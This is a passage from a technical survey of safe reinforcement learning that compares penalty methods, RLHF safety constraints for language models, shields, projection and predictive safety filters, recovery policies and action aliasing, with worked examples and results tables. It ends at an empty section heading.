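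The experiments covered eight simulated tasks, with five runs of 4 million steps for each method. The seven comparison methods included FAC, a single multiplier, the PID version, CRPO and feasible policy iteration (FPI). SAC-ALaM had the best combination of return and cost, averaged over all eight tasks and the last 10 per cent of training. FAC and the single multiplier oscillated strongly, while the PID version was steadier but often had lower returns. The paper gives learning curves and normalised scores but no table of returns or costs, so the size of the improvement on a given task is hard to judge.

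FPI is a particularly relevant comparison because it uses different update rules inside and outside the feasible region. On the harder tasks, where a robot must press buttons among hazards, FPI was too cautious and received less reward than SAC-ALaM. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain this, since FPI's lead author, Yujie Yang, also worked on SAC-ALaM. At least on these tasks, smoothly varying weights worked better than a fixed division into regions.

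A further test kept the quadratic term but replaced the regression with ordinary gradient ascent. Training oscillated more and the results were worse, so the regression itself helps.

The learned multipliers also changed sensibly with speed. As the robot moved faster, the multipliers rose around an obstacle, where it needed more room to brake, and fell inside the obstacle, which it would leave sooner. At high speed, FAC's network rated almost the whole area as highly dangerous. Zhang and colleagues call their multipliers well calibrated, but these maps show only that the values are plausible, not that they match the observed frequency of harm.

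### Penalties that start before a violation

With one multiplier that starts at zero, the penalty appears only after the policy has exceeded its limit. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, apply a penalty earlier. Their method shares the abbreviation PCPO with projection-based constrained policy optimization but works differently. If g = C(π) − L is the excess cost, the penalty is:

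−(1/τ)·log(−g) when g ≤ −1/τ²
τ·g + a constant otherwise

The constant makes the two parts meet. The penalty's slope acts as the multiplier. It is 1/(τ·(−g)) in the first part, so it grows as the policy nears the limit, and it stays at τ in the second. FPI-SAC's barrier has a similar shape, but its slope grows without bound, whereas this penalty also works for a policy over the limit.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a different curve in their algorithm, IP3O:

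g when g ≥ 0
α·(exp(g/α) − 1) when g < 0

This expression is negative below the limit, so it acts as a small bonus for staying safe. The bonus levels off at α, which caps how much the agent gains from being far more cautious than necessary.

The table compares the slopes of these penalties with that of max{0, g}, which is zero up to the limit. The second and third columns include a factor of 2 so that all three have the same slope above the limit.

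| Excess cost g | max{0, g} | IP3O, α = 0.5 | Log barrier, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.74 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 1.64 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An early penalty leaves a safety margin but gives up some reward. In the speed example, the best speed is the permitted 1 metre per second under max{0, g}, 0.71 under the IP3O curve and 0.50 under the log barrier. Yang and colleagues prove that the loss from their barrier is at most 1/τ for each constraint, plus a term for an exploration bonus. Here 1/τ is 0.5, so the loss in this example equals the barrier part of the bound. A higher τ would reduce the loss but make the penalty start more abruptly.

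Hazra and colleagues state that IP3O has the same solution as the constrained problem if the penalty factor is at least as large as the optimal multiplier. In the speed example, the factor of 2 exceeds the optimal multiplier of 1.25, but the solutions still differ, at 0.71 and 1, so the equivalence can hold only approximately.

The two papers also disagree about which existing methods penalise early. Hazra and colleagues say that IPO, an older method with a logarithmic barrier, acts only after a violation. Yang and colleagues class it as an early penalty, which is correct because a logarithmic barrier has a positive slope throughout the permitted region. But Yang and colleagues overstate the contrast with Lagrangian methods, because a learned multiplier can stay positive long after the cost has fallen below its limit, as it did in the speed example.

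Yang and colleagues tested their method on four simulated robots with speed limits, using six runs each. The results below list average return, then average cost. Hazra and colleagues class EPO as a method that penalises only after a violation.

| Robot (cost limit) | IPO | TRPO, one multiplier | EPO | Proactive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (250) | 1,096, 247 | 1,307, 259 | 1,119, 218 | 1,342, 239 |
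| Walker (333) | 3,138, 344 | 2,785, 295 | 2,672, 318 | 3,572, 313 |
| Ant (465) | 3,966, 505 | 3,444, 467 | 2,975, 442 | 3,752, 449 |
| HalfCheetah (450) | 3,835, 476 | 3,303, 515 | 2,680, 429 | 3,747, 432 |

The proactive method and EPO both met every limit, but EPO's returns were 17 to 28 per cent lower. IPO exceeded three of the limits even though its penalty also starts early, so an early start isn't enough to meet every limit. The proactive method differs from IPO in the linear part of its penalty and in the exploration bonus, which rewards actions that strongly affect cost when the policy is near its limit. As printed, the formula for this bonus uses the absolute size of the effect, so it rewards an action equally whether it raises or lowers the cost.

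IP3O had the fewest violations on two of the three groups of tasks and was close to the best on the third. Hazra and colleagues used a different α for each group. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 on two running robots raised the reward but led to frequent violations, so α needs tuning.

Both methods apply their penalty to the policy's average cost. A scheme that switches by state can also start its penalty early, but it does so with a lower threshold that states reach before harm is near. Applying a curve like IP3O's to each state's danger score could make the change at the threshold less abrupt.

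### How large the penalty must be

If the designer fixes the penalty in advance, it must be large enough that no reward can make an unsafe path worthwhile. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, Zhang and Guo (2022) derive a sufficient size. They train a classifier to distinguish state–action pairs that came before a failure from pairs drawn from all the data, then convert its output into a probability of failure p. The agent receives r − λ·p in place of the reward r. Training also ends an episode early when p exceeds a threshold q.

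Their derivation compares the best possible unsafe path with the worst possible safe one. The unsafe path fails after H steps and earns the maximum reward at each step. Its risk passes q after T steps, so from then on each step costs it at least λ·q. The safe path has the same length, earns the minimum reward at each step and pays no penalty. The safe path has the higher discounted return if:

λ > (1 − γ^H)·(r_max − r_min) / (q·γ^T·(1 − γ^(H−T)))

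To estimate T, Zhang and Guo assume that risk rises in a straight line from its initial value p₀ to 1 at the failure. T is then H·(q − p₀)/(1 − p₀), rounded down.

From 10 metres, the example vehicle crashes on its seventh step, and its reward is between 0 and 2. With γ = 0.9, p₀ = 0 and q = 0.6, T is 4 and λ must exceed 9.8. With q = 0.9, T is 6 and λ must exceed 21.8, because the penalty must cancel the reward in a single step.

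The bound becomes very large when failures come late. With γ = 0.99, q = 0.9 and a failure at step 1,000, λ must be about 15,000 times the difference between the highest and lowest reward. A much smaller penalty would usually be enough, since real paths are rarely as extreme as the two in the proof. The algorithm raises λ whenever a new failure increases the bound, so one late failure could make the agent far too cautious.

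Several assumptions are also restrictive. Rewards must be bounded, and harm must be a single event that ends the episode, so the bound doesn't cover costs that vary in size or recur. The safe path must have zero predicted risk. The straight-line assumption fails even for the example vehicle, whose true risk is 1 at every step because it is certain to crash from the start.

In tests on four simulated robots, with three runs each, the method reached high returns with far fewer falls during training than two methods with learned penalty weights. It roughly matched a method that learns a model of the dynamics, doing slightly worse on two robots and better on the other two. Because the tested method also stops risky episodes early, these results don't show how much the penalty contributed.

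### Penalising each unsafe response from a language model

Developers of language models also have to choose whether to penalise individual cases or the average. They often train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's preferences and scores the responses. The prompt acts as the state and the response as the action. In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which adds a cost model that scores harmfulness. A cost above zero means the response is unsafe, and a Lagrange multiplier keeps the average cost at or below zero.

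Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that when the safety limit applies to average cost, very safe responses can offset unsafe ones. They call this safety compensation. In their example, one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit although half its responses are unsafe.

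Their algorithm, RePO, replaces every negative cost with zero before averaging. The average in the example becomes 2.5, and only a safer second response can bring it down. In each batch, RePO uses a different objective for safe and unsafe prompt–response pairs:

safe pair: reward
unsafe pair: (reward − λ·cost) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 3, an unsafe pair's update weights reward by 0.25 and cost by 0.75. RePO therefore switches between a plain and a penalised update for each sample. It chooses the rule from the measured cost of a finished response, while the three-level scheme uses a prediction made before harm occurs. This difference matters less for a language model in training, because nobody has to act on its responses.

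The weight λ grows with the average rectified cost, up to a maximum, and never falls. Peng and colleagues stress that λ isn't a Lagrange multiplier. The theory behind Lagrangian methods usually requires a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, which is impossible here because the limit is zero and a rectified cost can't be negative.

The two trained models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, are small. SACPO, a comparison method, trains directly on preference data and handles safety and helpfulness one after the other. The cost model and GPT-4 judged safety on different sets of prompts.

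| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
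| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF illustrates the problem. Its version of Alpaca-7B had an average cost of −12.5, far below the limit, but more than 9 per cent of its responses were unsafe. RePO was the safest method on both models by either measure. It aimed for safety on nearly all prompts, but GPT-4 still judged more than a quarter of its responses unsafe. The cost model's scores are weaker evidence because RePO trained against that model.

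Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also rectify the cost but do so after averaging. With a fixed λ, they maximise:

average reward − λ·max{0, average cost − L}

This policy-level switch uses only the reward to update the policy while the average cost is within the limit, and adds the penalty when the cost exceeds the limit.

Pandit and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between −R_max and R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy under this objective gets at least as much reward as the best policy that meets the limit, and exceeds the limit by at most ε. Their argument is that a policy can't benefit from breaking the limit if the penalty outweighs the largest possible gain in reward. But that gain can be as large as 2·R_max when rewards may be negative, so the general guarantee needs λ to be at least 2·R_max/ε. The theorem also applies only to the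 best policy, which training may not find. In practice, they use a moderate fixed λ.

They reject constraints on each sample, arguing that these would require controlling the worst possible response and so make training brittle. This is a fair objection to a literal guarantee for every response, but it applies much less to RePO's actual update, which averages the rectified costs and caps λ, so no single response can dominate.

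Rectifying the average doesn't stop safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones if costs can be strongly negative. Costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, so with a limit of zero there would be no penalty. Pandit and colleagues largely avoid this because their cost model gives scores between 0 and 1, so a safe response can't lower the average much. Some offsetting is still possible, since with a limit of 0.1, nine responses that score 0 and one that scores 0.9 average 0.09, and the unsafe one isn't penalized.

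Their criticism of existing cost models is more serious for RePO. Dai and colleagues' cost model learns partly from comparisons between responses, so it can give a harmless response a positive cost just because an alternative was safer. It also reacts to keywords. For example, it rated a refusal to help someone obtain sensitive government data as unsafe, apparently because it contained words such as "dangerous" and "unethical". RePO trains with this cost model, and its rectified penalty preserves such errors, which an ordinary average might have cancelled out.

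Pandit and colleagues instead train their cost model on safe and unsafe labels, and report about 92 per cent agreement with human judgements of safety. People preferred their method's responses in about 60 per cent of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. These results reflect both the new cost model and the fixed penalty, so they don't show whether it is better to rectify each sample or the average. If one harmful response matters no matter how safe the others are, penalising each sample fits the goal better, provided the cost model is accurate enough to identify the unsafe ones.

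## Filtering actions in critical states

A penalised update changes the policy only after the agent has acted. Suppose the example vehicle is 0.5 metres from the wall and its policy outputs a speed of 1.5 metres per second. The vehicle crashes on this step because the multiplier, however large, affects only later steps. Long training with penalties makes such an action less likely, but the policy may still output it in a state it has rarely visited, or when it samples actions at random.

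A safety filter can change an action before the agent executes it. The vehicle's filter replaces the proposed speed u with the smaller of u and the distance d. At 0.5 metres, it reduces a proposed speed of 1.5 to 0.5, a correction of 1.0. At 3 metres, it leaves the same proposed speed unchanged.

Few systems have such a simple rule for which actions are safe. Designers mainly use four kinds of filter:

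| Filter | What it needs | Work at each step | If it finds no safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | A formal specification and a finite model of the environment | Look up the allowed actions | Can't happen while the environment follows the model |
| Barrier projection | A barrier function and a one-step model | Solve a small optimisation problem or apply a formula | The designer must relax the condition or provide a fallback |
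| Predictive filter | A model for many steps and a small region known to be safe | Plan a path into that region | Follow the last plan that worked |
| Recovery policy | Recorded violations | Evaluate a critic and sometimes a second policy | Execute the recovery action anyway |

Shields, barrier projections and predictive filters can have a proof of safety, but the proof holds only if their model is correct. A recovery policy relies on a learned critic's estimate of safety.

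### Shields built from a specification

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes a shield before training starts. The method uses two automata, machines with a finite number of states that read one event at a time. One automaton encodes the specification and enters an error state as soon as the agent breaks a rule. The other is a coarse model of the environment, called an abstraction, which must include everything the real environment can do.

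Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The construction has three steps:

1. Combine the automata into a game. On each turn the environment picks any observation that the abstraction allows, and the system then picks an action.
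2. Find the winning region, the states from which the system can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. A solver removes the error state, then every state from which the environment can force the game into a removed state, and repeats this until nothing changes.
3. In each remaining state, allow only the actions that keep the game in the winning region.

The game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nothing flows out. Opening the valve at 95 litres breaks no rule immediately, but it can make an overflow unavoidable. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since closing it at 3 litres could empty the tank within three seconds.

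A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield replaces any forbidden action the agent chooses with a safe one. With a post-posed shield, the agent can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. After a replacement, the learner can penalize the rejected action or credit it with the reward that followed.

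Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves at least one action available and that the agent never breaks the specification. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a violation.

All these proofs assume that the abstraction covers the real tank's behavior. If the tank does something the abstraction rules out, the game moves to a state that counts as a win for the system, because the shield only has to work in environments that match its model. The construction allows every action from then on, so a single unexpected observation can disable the shield. A designer should therefore make the abstraction conservative and add a separate fallback.

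Computing the shields took two seconds or less in the experiments with reported times. But the number of game states can be as large as the product of the two automata's sizes, so the computation grows quickly as the abstraction becomes more detailed. The abstraction can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. For a simulated car driving around a block, it only had to record which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game Seaquest, a shield prevented every violation of two rules about when a submarine may surface, without changing the agent's performance.

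### Projecting to the nearest safe action

When actions are continuous, a shield can't list them all. A projection filter instead executes the action closest to the proposed one that meets the barrier condition, B(s′) ≥ α·B(s). If the barrier's next value is linear in the action, at least approximately, the filter can solve this quadratic programme:

minimise |x − u|² subject to aᵀx ≥ c

Here u is the proposed action and x is the executed one. The vector a points in the direction that raises the barrier fastest, and c sets how far the action must go in that direction. With several constraints, the filter needs a numerical solver. With only one, the solution has a closed form:

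x = u + [max(0, c − aᵀu) / |a|²]·a

If the proposed action already meets the condition, the second term is zero. Otherwise, the formula moves the action to the nearest point on the edge of the permitted set.

For the vehicle, let B = d and α = 0. The condition is then d − x ≥ 0, so a = −1 and c = −d. The formula gives x = u − max(0, u − d), which is the smaller of u and d. With α = 0.5, the filter would limit the speed to 0.25 when d is 0.5 metres.

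When there is more than one action variable, the filter spreads the correction across them. Suppose a drone's eastward and northward speeds must add up to no more than 1, and its policy proposes (1, 0.5). Then a = (−1, −1), c = −1 and the shortfall is 0.5. Dividing the shortfall by |a|² = 2 gives 0.25, so the filter lowers both speeds by 0.25 and executes (0.75, 0.25).

The agent stays safe forever if it starts in a safe state, the model predicts the next state correctly, and every safe state has an action that meets the condition. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a comparative review, describes the last requirement as the main difficulty for nonlinear systems with limited actuators.

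If no available action meets the condition, the quadratic programme has no solution. The closed form ignores the limits on actions, so it can still return an answer, but that answer may require the heavy lorry to brake harder than its brakes allow. A designer can add a slack variable, which permits a violation of the condition but penalises it. The programme then always has a solution, but the guarantee no longer holds.

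*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) applies the same formula without a known model. Its safety layer learns from data how each constraint's value changes with the action, and assumes that this relationship is linear in each state. The correction needs only a few vector products and a maximum, so it adds almost no computing time. Gradients can also pass through it during training.

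The paper also tests a general neural network in place of the linear model, which requires the filter to search for a safe action by gradient descent, with a penalty weight to tune for each constraint. This version found safe actions, but the paper describes it as inferior to the formula. Both versions use a learned constraint model, so an error in the model can let an unsafe action through.

### Checking for a safe continuation

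A predictive filter plans more than one step ahead. Besides a model, it needs a terminal set, a small region where a known controller can keep the system safe forever. For the heavy lorry, this could be standing still in front of the wall. At each step, the filter searches for a sequence of actions that avoids every violation and ends in the terminal set, with a first action as close as possible to the proposed one. It executes that first action and then plans again.

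Suppose the lorry is 10 metres from the wall, travelling at 4 metres per second, and can brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. Its policy outputs an action that holds this speed for one second. The lorry would then be 6 metres from the wall but need 8 metres to stop, so no safe plan begins with this action. The smallest sufficient change is to brake at about 0.47 metres per second squared. After one second the lorry is then 6.23 metres from the wall, travelling at 3.53 metres per second, and needs all of that distance to stop. A one-step filter with B = d and α = 0 would have let the lorry hold its speed, because it would still have been 6 metres from the wall after one second.

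If the model is exact, a filter that has found one plan can always find another, because the rest of the old plan still works at the next step and the terminal controller can extend it. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that the filter never has to compute the full safe set, because any state from which it can plan a safe path into the small terminal set is also safe. That path has to fit within the horizon. With a three-second horizon, the filter would have to keep the lorry slow enough to stop within three seconds, however far away the wall was.

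If the solver finds no plan, *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) follows the rest of the last successful plan into the terminal set. To allow for an uncertain model, the method surrounds the planned path with a tube that contains the true path with a chosen probability, and tightens the constraints so that the whole tube is safe.

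Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that small model errors can still make a predictive filter fail. They add a second planning problem that permits constraint violations but penalizes them, so it always has a solution. Its plans steer the system back towards states where the original problem can be solved, but they can't undo a violation that has already happened.

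Planning also takes the most computation of these checks. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, the planning problem is a quadratic programme if the dynamics and constraints are linear. For nonlinear dynamics it is nonconvex, so it is slower to solve and a solver may fail to find a plan even when one exists.

Model predictive shielding is a simpler version. It simulates one fixed backup policy from the next state instead of searching over all plans, and accepts the proposed action if the backup policy stays safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* identifies a structural weakness in judging safety by what the backup policy could do rather than what the task policy would do. For example, if the backup can only brake in a straight line, the filter rejects an action even when the task policy would steer safely past the obstacle.

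### Learning the backup policy without losing the proof

A better backup policy makes the filter less cautious. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, train one with reinforcement learning and still prove that the filtered agent is safe. Their method, PS2-RL, works as follows:

1. Find a small base set around a resting state, and prove that a simple controller can keep the system there.
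2. Train a backup policy to reach the base set. It scores β^N for arriving safely in N steps, with β below 1, and zero for failing, so it learns to arrive quickly.
3. Fix the backup policy and train a task policy whose actions pass through a projection.

The projection simulates the backup policy from the current state and calculates how changing the present action would shift each point on the simulated path. This gives constraints that are linear in the action, and a quadratic programme finds the nearest action that meets them all. If the backup policy can safely reach the base set from the current state, its own action meets every constraint, so the programme has a solution.

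The backup network does not have to be proven to work, because the simulation checks at every step whether it does. A badly trained backup shrinks the permitted region but does not make it unsafe. The safety theorem holds for any task policy, even an untrained one, if the agent starts inside the region and the dynamics are known and deterministic. In practice, the filter checks only a finite number of points along the path, so the proof also requires smooth dynamics and a fast enough control rate to ensure safety between those points.

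Yun and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a vertical loop while staying below a ceiling at 3 metres. The top of the loop was at 3.5 metres, so no safe policy could follow it exactly. They trained each method ten times and ran each policy for 1,000 episodes.

| Method | Safe episodes | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, high fixed penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
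| SAC, learned penalty weight | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 100% | 1.99 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.59 m |

The high fixed penalty was nearly as safe as the filters, with a worst violation of only 4 millimetres, but its position error was almost twice that of PS2-RL with the learned backup. The learned backup could recover from 84 per cent of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60 per cent for the hand-designed one, which helps explain the difference between the last two rows.

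Without the projection, none of the trained policy's episodes was safe, as it had not learned to avoid the ceiling by itself. Adding the projection only after training kept every episode safe, but the tracking errors were 41 to 45 per cent larger than when the policy had trained with it.

The quadrotor's task policy took about 13 hours to train on one graphics processor, and each decision took 0.62 milliseconds. Adding two walls to the ceiling raised the number of inequalities from 110 to 312, but the decision time rose only to 0.82 milliseconds. The method's main limitation is that it needs a known, deterministic model. The theorem doesn't cover an unexpected gust of wind, and the researchers haven't yet tested the method on a real robot.

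### Recovery policies

Without a reliable model, a filter has to learn from data which actions are dangerous. Testing can bound its failure rate but can't show that it is zero. If 1,000 independent episodes contain no violation, for example, the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This bound applies only to the policy and conditions tested.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) introduced an influential early design with two policies, a task policy that learns only to earn reward and a recovery policy that learns only to reduce risk. A risk critic scores each action the task policy proposes, and the recovery policy takes over whenever the score is above a threshold ε.

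The critic learns by reducing the squared difference between its output and Srinivasan and colleagues' target for the probability of failure. The next action in that target comes from the two policies combined, so the critic estimates the risk of an action when the recovery policy can help afterwards.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tried two kinds of recovery policy. The model-free kind is a network that follows the critic's gradient towards actions with lower risk. The model-based kind learns a model of the dynamics, plans several steps ahead and picks the sequence of actions with the lowest total risk.

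The critic and the recovery policy both train on recorded violations before the task begins, and they keep learning during it. For the navigation tasks, the researchers collected these violations by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a robot had to lift one block without toppling others, they recorded 20,000 transitions, 363 of which contained violations.

The experiments compared methods by their ratio of successes to violations during training. On six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, it was three times as high, although this test had only three runs per method. The model-free version did much worse than the model-based one on the two block-lifting tasks. Without training in advance, performance on the main block-lifting task fell sharply,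 while stopping the updates during the task had a much smaller effect. The method still worked well on that task with only 1,000 recorded transitions.

Recovery RL doesn't check whether the recovery action is itself safe. The recovery policy was already in control during more than 80 per cent of violations in the maze task and more than 95 per cent in the main block-lifting task. The maze settings suggest one reason. With the discount factor of 0.5, an accurate critic would score a certain violation at 0.125 three steps ahead and 0.25 two steps ahead. The threshold was 0.15, so the recovery policy would have only two steps to prevent the violation. But on the surgical robot, the recovery policy wasn't active during any of the violations, so the critic had missed the danger.

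The researchers suggest that the critic could call a human supervisor where recovery is hard to learn. That would help in the maze only if the warning came early enough for a person to act, and it wouldn't help on the surgical robot, where the critic gave no warning.

### A critic that looks a fixed distance ahead

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) aims to provide earlier warning of falls. Its critic predicts whether a walking robot will stay up for the next H steps. Each recorded state gets the label 1 if the robot didn't fall within H steps and 0 if it did. Later falls count for less in training because their link to the state is less certain.

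Five critics train separately, and the filter averages the most pessimistic predictions. It then treats the result as a barrier and corrects the action with a version of the closed form:

x = u + [max(0, c − aᵀu) / (|a|² + σ²/λ_s)]·a

Here a is the gradient of the predicted safety with respect to the action, σ is the standard deviation of the five predictions, and λ_s is a fixed penalty weight on slack. The added term prevents very large corrections where the critic's prediction barely changes with the action. With a shortfall of 0.1, |a| = 0.01, σ = 0.5 and λ_s = 1,000, it reduces the correction from 10 to 2.9.

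The same term weakens the filter when the critics disagree, which is most likely in unfamiliar states. The pessimistic average partly offsets this weakening, because disagreement also lowers the predicted safety. By contrast, Shithil and Liu's method hands control to a recovery policy when data are scarce.

Ju and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground and tested it with random pushes, noisy actions and uneven terrain. Their method generally succeeded more often than ordinary PPO and PPO with a learned one-step barrier. The paper shows these results only as curves, so the exact improvement is hard to state.

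It gives more detail on how well the critic predicts falls when something pushes the robot. SafeFall is an earlier fall predictor.

| Terrain | Predictor | Warning before a fall | Unsafe episodes missed | False alarms in safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | New critic | 30.0 steps | 8.0% | 7.4% |
| Flat | SafeFall | 12.1 steps | 16.8% | 1.6% |
| Uneven | New critic | 24.8 steps | 17.6% | 6.1% |
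| Uneven | SafeFall | 16.8 steps | 24.8% | 1.3% |

At 50 steps per second, the new critic gave 0.6 seconds of warning on flat ground, compared with 0.24 for SafeFall. It missed fewer falls but raised more false alarms, which is a reasonable trade-off if the filter's corrections are small. The paper reports an accuracy of 62 per cent for flat ground, but error rates of 8.0 and 7.4 per cent would imply an accuracy above 92 per cent, so the figures can't all use the definitions given.

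A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best compromise. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious, which lowered the return and sometimes the success rate. But the paper's list of settings gives a horizon of 5, so it is unclear which value produced the main results.

The filter doesn't need a model of the dynamics once the robot is running, and its formula takes little compute. But the formula doesn't include limits on the robot's actions, and the slack allows the robot to execute an action that is still unsafe according to the critic. The researchers haven't tested the filter on a real robot, and propose to fine-tune the critic on real-world data next.

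## Learning from an action the filter changed

At 0.5 metres from the wall, the example vehicle's policy proposes a speed of 1.5 metres per second and the filter reduces it to 0.5. The vehicle earns 0.5 points and stops at the wall. This reward results from the executed speed, not the one the policy proposed. The learning algorithm therefore needs a rule for which action to record and whether to penalise the difference.

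### Recording the proposed or the executed action

| What the learner records | On-policy learner | Off-policy learner |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action with the reward that followed | Valid | Valid while the filter stays the same |
| Executed action only | Biased | Valid, but gives no information about blocked actions |
| Both actions | Valid if the policy update uses the proposed one | Valid, and shows the size of each correction |
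| Blocked action with a penalty | Valid, but for a changed objective | Valid, but for a changed objective |

On-policy methods such as PPO multiply each action's advantage by its score, ∇log π(u | s), the direction that makes the action more likely. If the policy samples a speed u from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score for the mean is (u − μ)/σ². The score averages zero over the policy's own samples, so an error in the critic's estimate of a state's value adds noise to the update but doesn't bias it.

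Recording the executed action breaks this property. With μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.5, about 98 per cent of proposals at 0.5 metres are above the limit, so the filter nearly always executes 0.5. The score of that speed is (0.5 − 1.5)/0.25 = −4. The direction of the update then depends on the critic's error. If the critic's value for the state is 1 point too low, the advantage is +1 and the update lowers the mean speed. If the value is 1 point too high, the advantage is −1 and the update raises the mean speed further into the unsafe range.

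An off-policy critic can validly learn from the executed action, because the recorded transition shows how the environment responded to that action, whether the policy or the filter chose it. The next action in the critic's target must then pass through the filter too. The training data contain no blocked actions, so the critic has to extrapolate their values and may overestimate them. Storing the proposed actions instead avoids this gap, but the transitions then describe the environment and the filter together, and they go out of date if the designer changes the filter or the filter learns.

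Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the shield must stay on after training, whether the learner penalises rejected actions or credits them with the reward that followed. If the learner credits them, an unsafe action can become part of the best policy, because the shield always replaces it with a safe one. A penalty discourages unsafe actions but does not guarantee that the final policy avoids them all. If the agent submits a ranked list of actions, the learner can apply either update to every rejected action on the list at once.

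### The filter as part of the environment or the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training with a filter that executes the safe action nearest to the proposed one. For example, the policy might propose a speed of 1.5 metres per second and the filter might reduce it to 0.5. If the filter is part of the environment, the learner treats 1.5 as the action and learns its effects from experience. If the filter is part of the policy, the learner treats 0.5 as the action and differentiates through the filter to work out how the proposal should change.

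They prove that the best achievable value is the same in both cases. For some algorithms, every update is also the same. A2C, a standard on-policy actor-critic method, samples its actions at random, and its critic learns only the value of each state, so the critic never takes an action as input. With the same starting parameters and data, both versions of A2C produce the same sequence of policies.

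The two versions differ for deterministic policies, whose updates follow the slope of an action-value function. With the filter in the environment, the critic learns Q(s, u) for the proposed action u, and the ordinary update needs no change. With the filter in the policy, the critic learns Q(s, x) for the executed action x. The chain rule then adds a factor to the update:

θ ← θ + η·∇π(s)·J·∇Q(s, x)

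J is the matrix of derivatives of the executed action with respect to the proposed one, and ∇Q is the gradient of Q with respect to x.

### Action aliasing

Action aliasing occurs when a filter maps several unsafe proposals to the same safe action. In the drone example, the filter changes the proposed eastward and northward speeds of (1, 0.5), (1.5, 1) and (2, 1.5) to (0.75, 0.25). All three proposals lead to the same next state and reward, although (2, 1.5) is much further from being safe.

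Aliasing removes part of the gradient. When one constraint aᵀx ≥ c is active, the projection formula is x = u + [(c − aᵀu)/|a|²]·a. Differentiating it with respect to u gives:

J = I − a·aᵀ/|a|²

Multiplying J by a gives a − a = 0, so the policy receives no gradient in the direction of the correction. For the drone, a = (−1, −1) and J has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). If the critic's gradient is (1, 0), towards a higher eastward speed, the policy receives (0.5, −0.5), which raises eastward speed and lowers northward speed along the boundary. If the critic's gradient is (−1, −1), towards slowing down in both directions, the policy receives (0, 0). The policy therefore can't move back towards the safe set, even when the best action lies inside it. At a corner, where several constraints are active, the gradient is lost in even more directions.

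At 0.5 metres, the executed speed is 0.5 whether the policy proposes 1.4, 1.5 or 1.6, so J = 0. Because the vehicle has only one action variable, the whole gradient is lost.

When the filter is part of the environment, the problem occurs in the critic. An accurate critic gives 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 the same value, so its slope is also zero. But a learned critic is never exact, and its errors can leave a slope that moves the policy out of the flat region. If the filter is instead part of the policy, its derivative there is exactly zero regardless of the critic's accuracy. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more harm in this case.

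They illustrate both cases with a simulated quadrotor in one fixed state, where the best action is safe. After training a critic on random actions, they took 50 gradient steps from an unsafe proposed action. Without a filter, the proposal reached the best action. With the filter in the environment, the proposal never entered the safe set, and its projection wasn't the best action. With the filter in the policy, the proposal didn't move in the direction of the correction.

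### Penalising the correction

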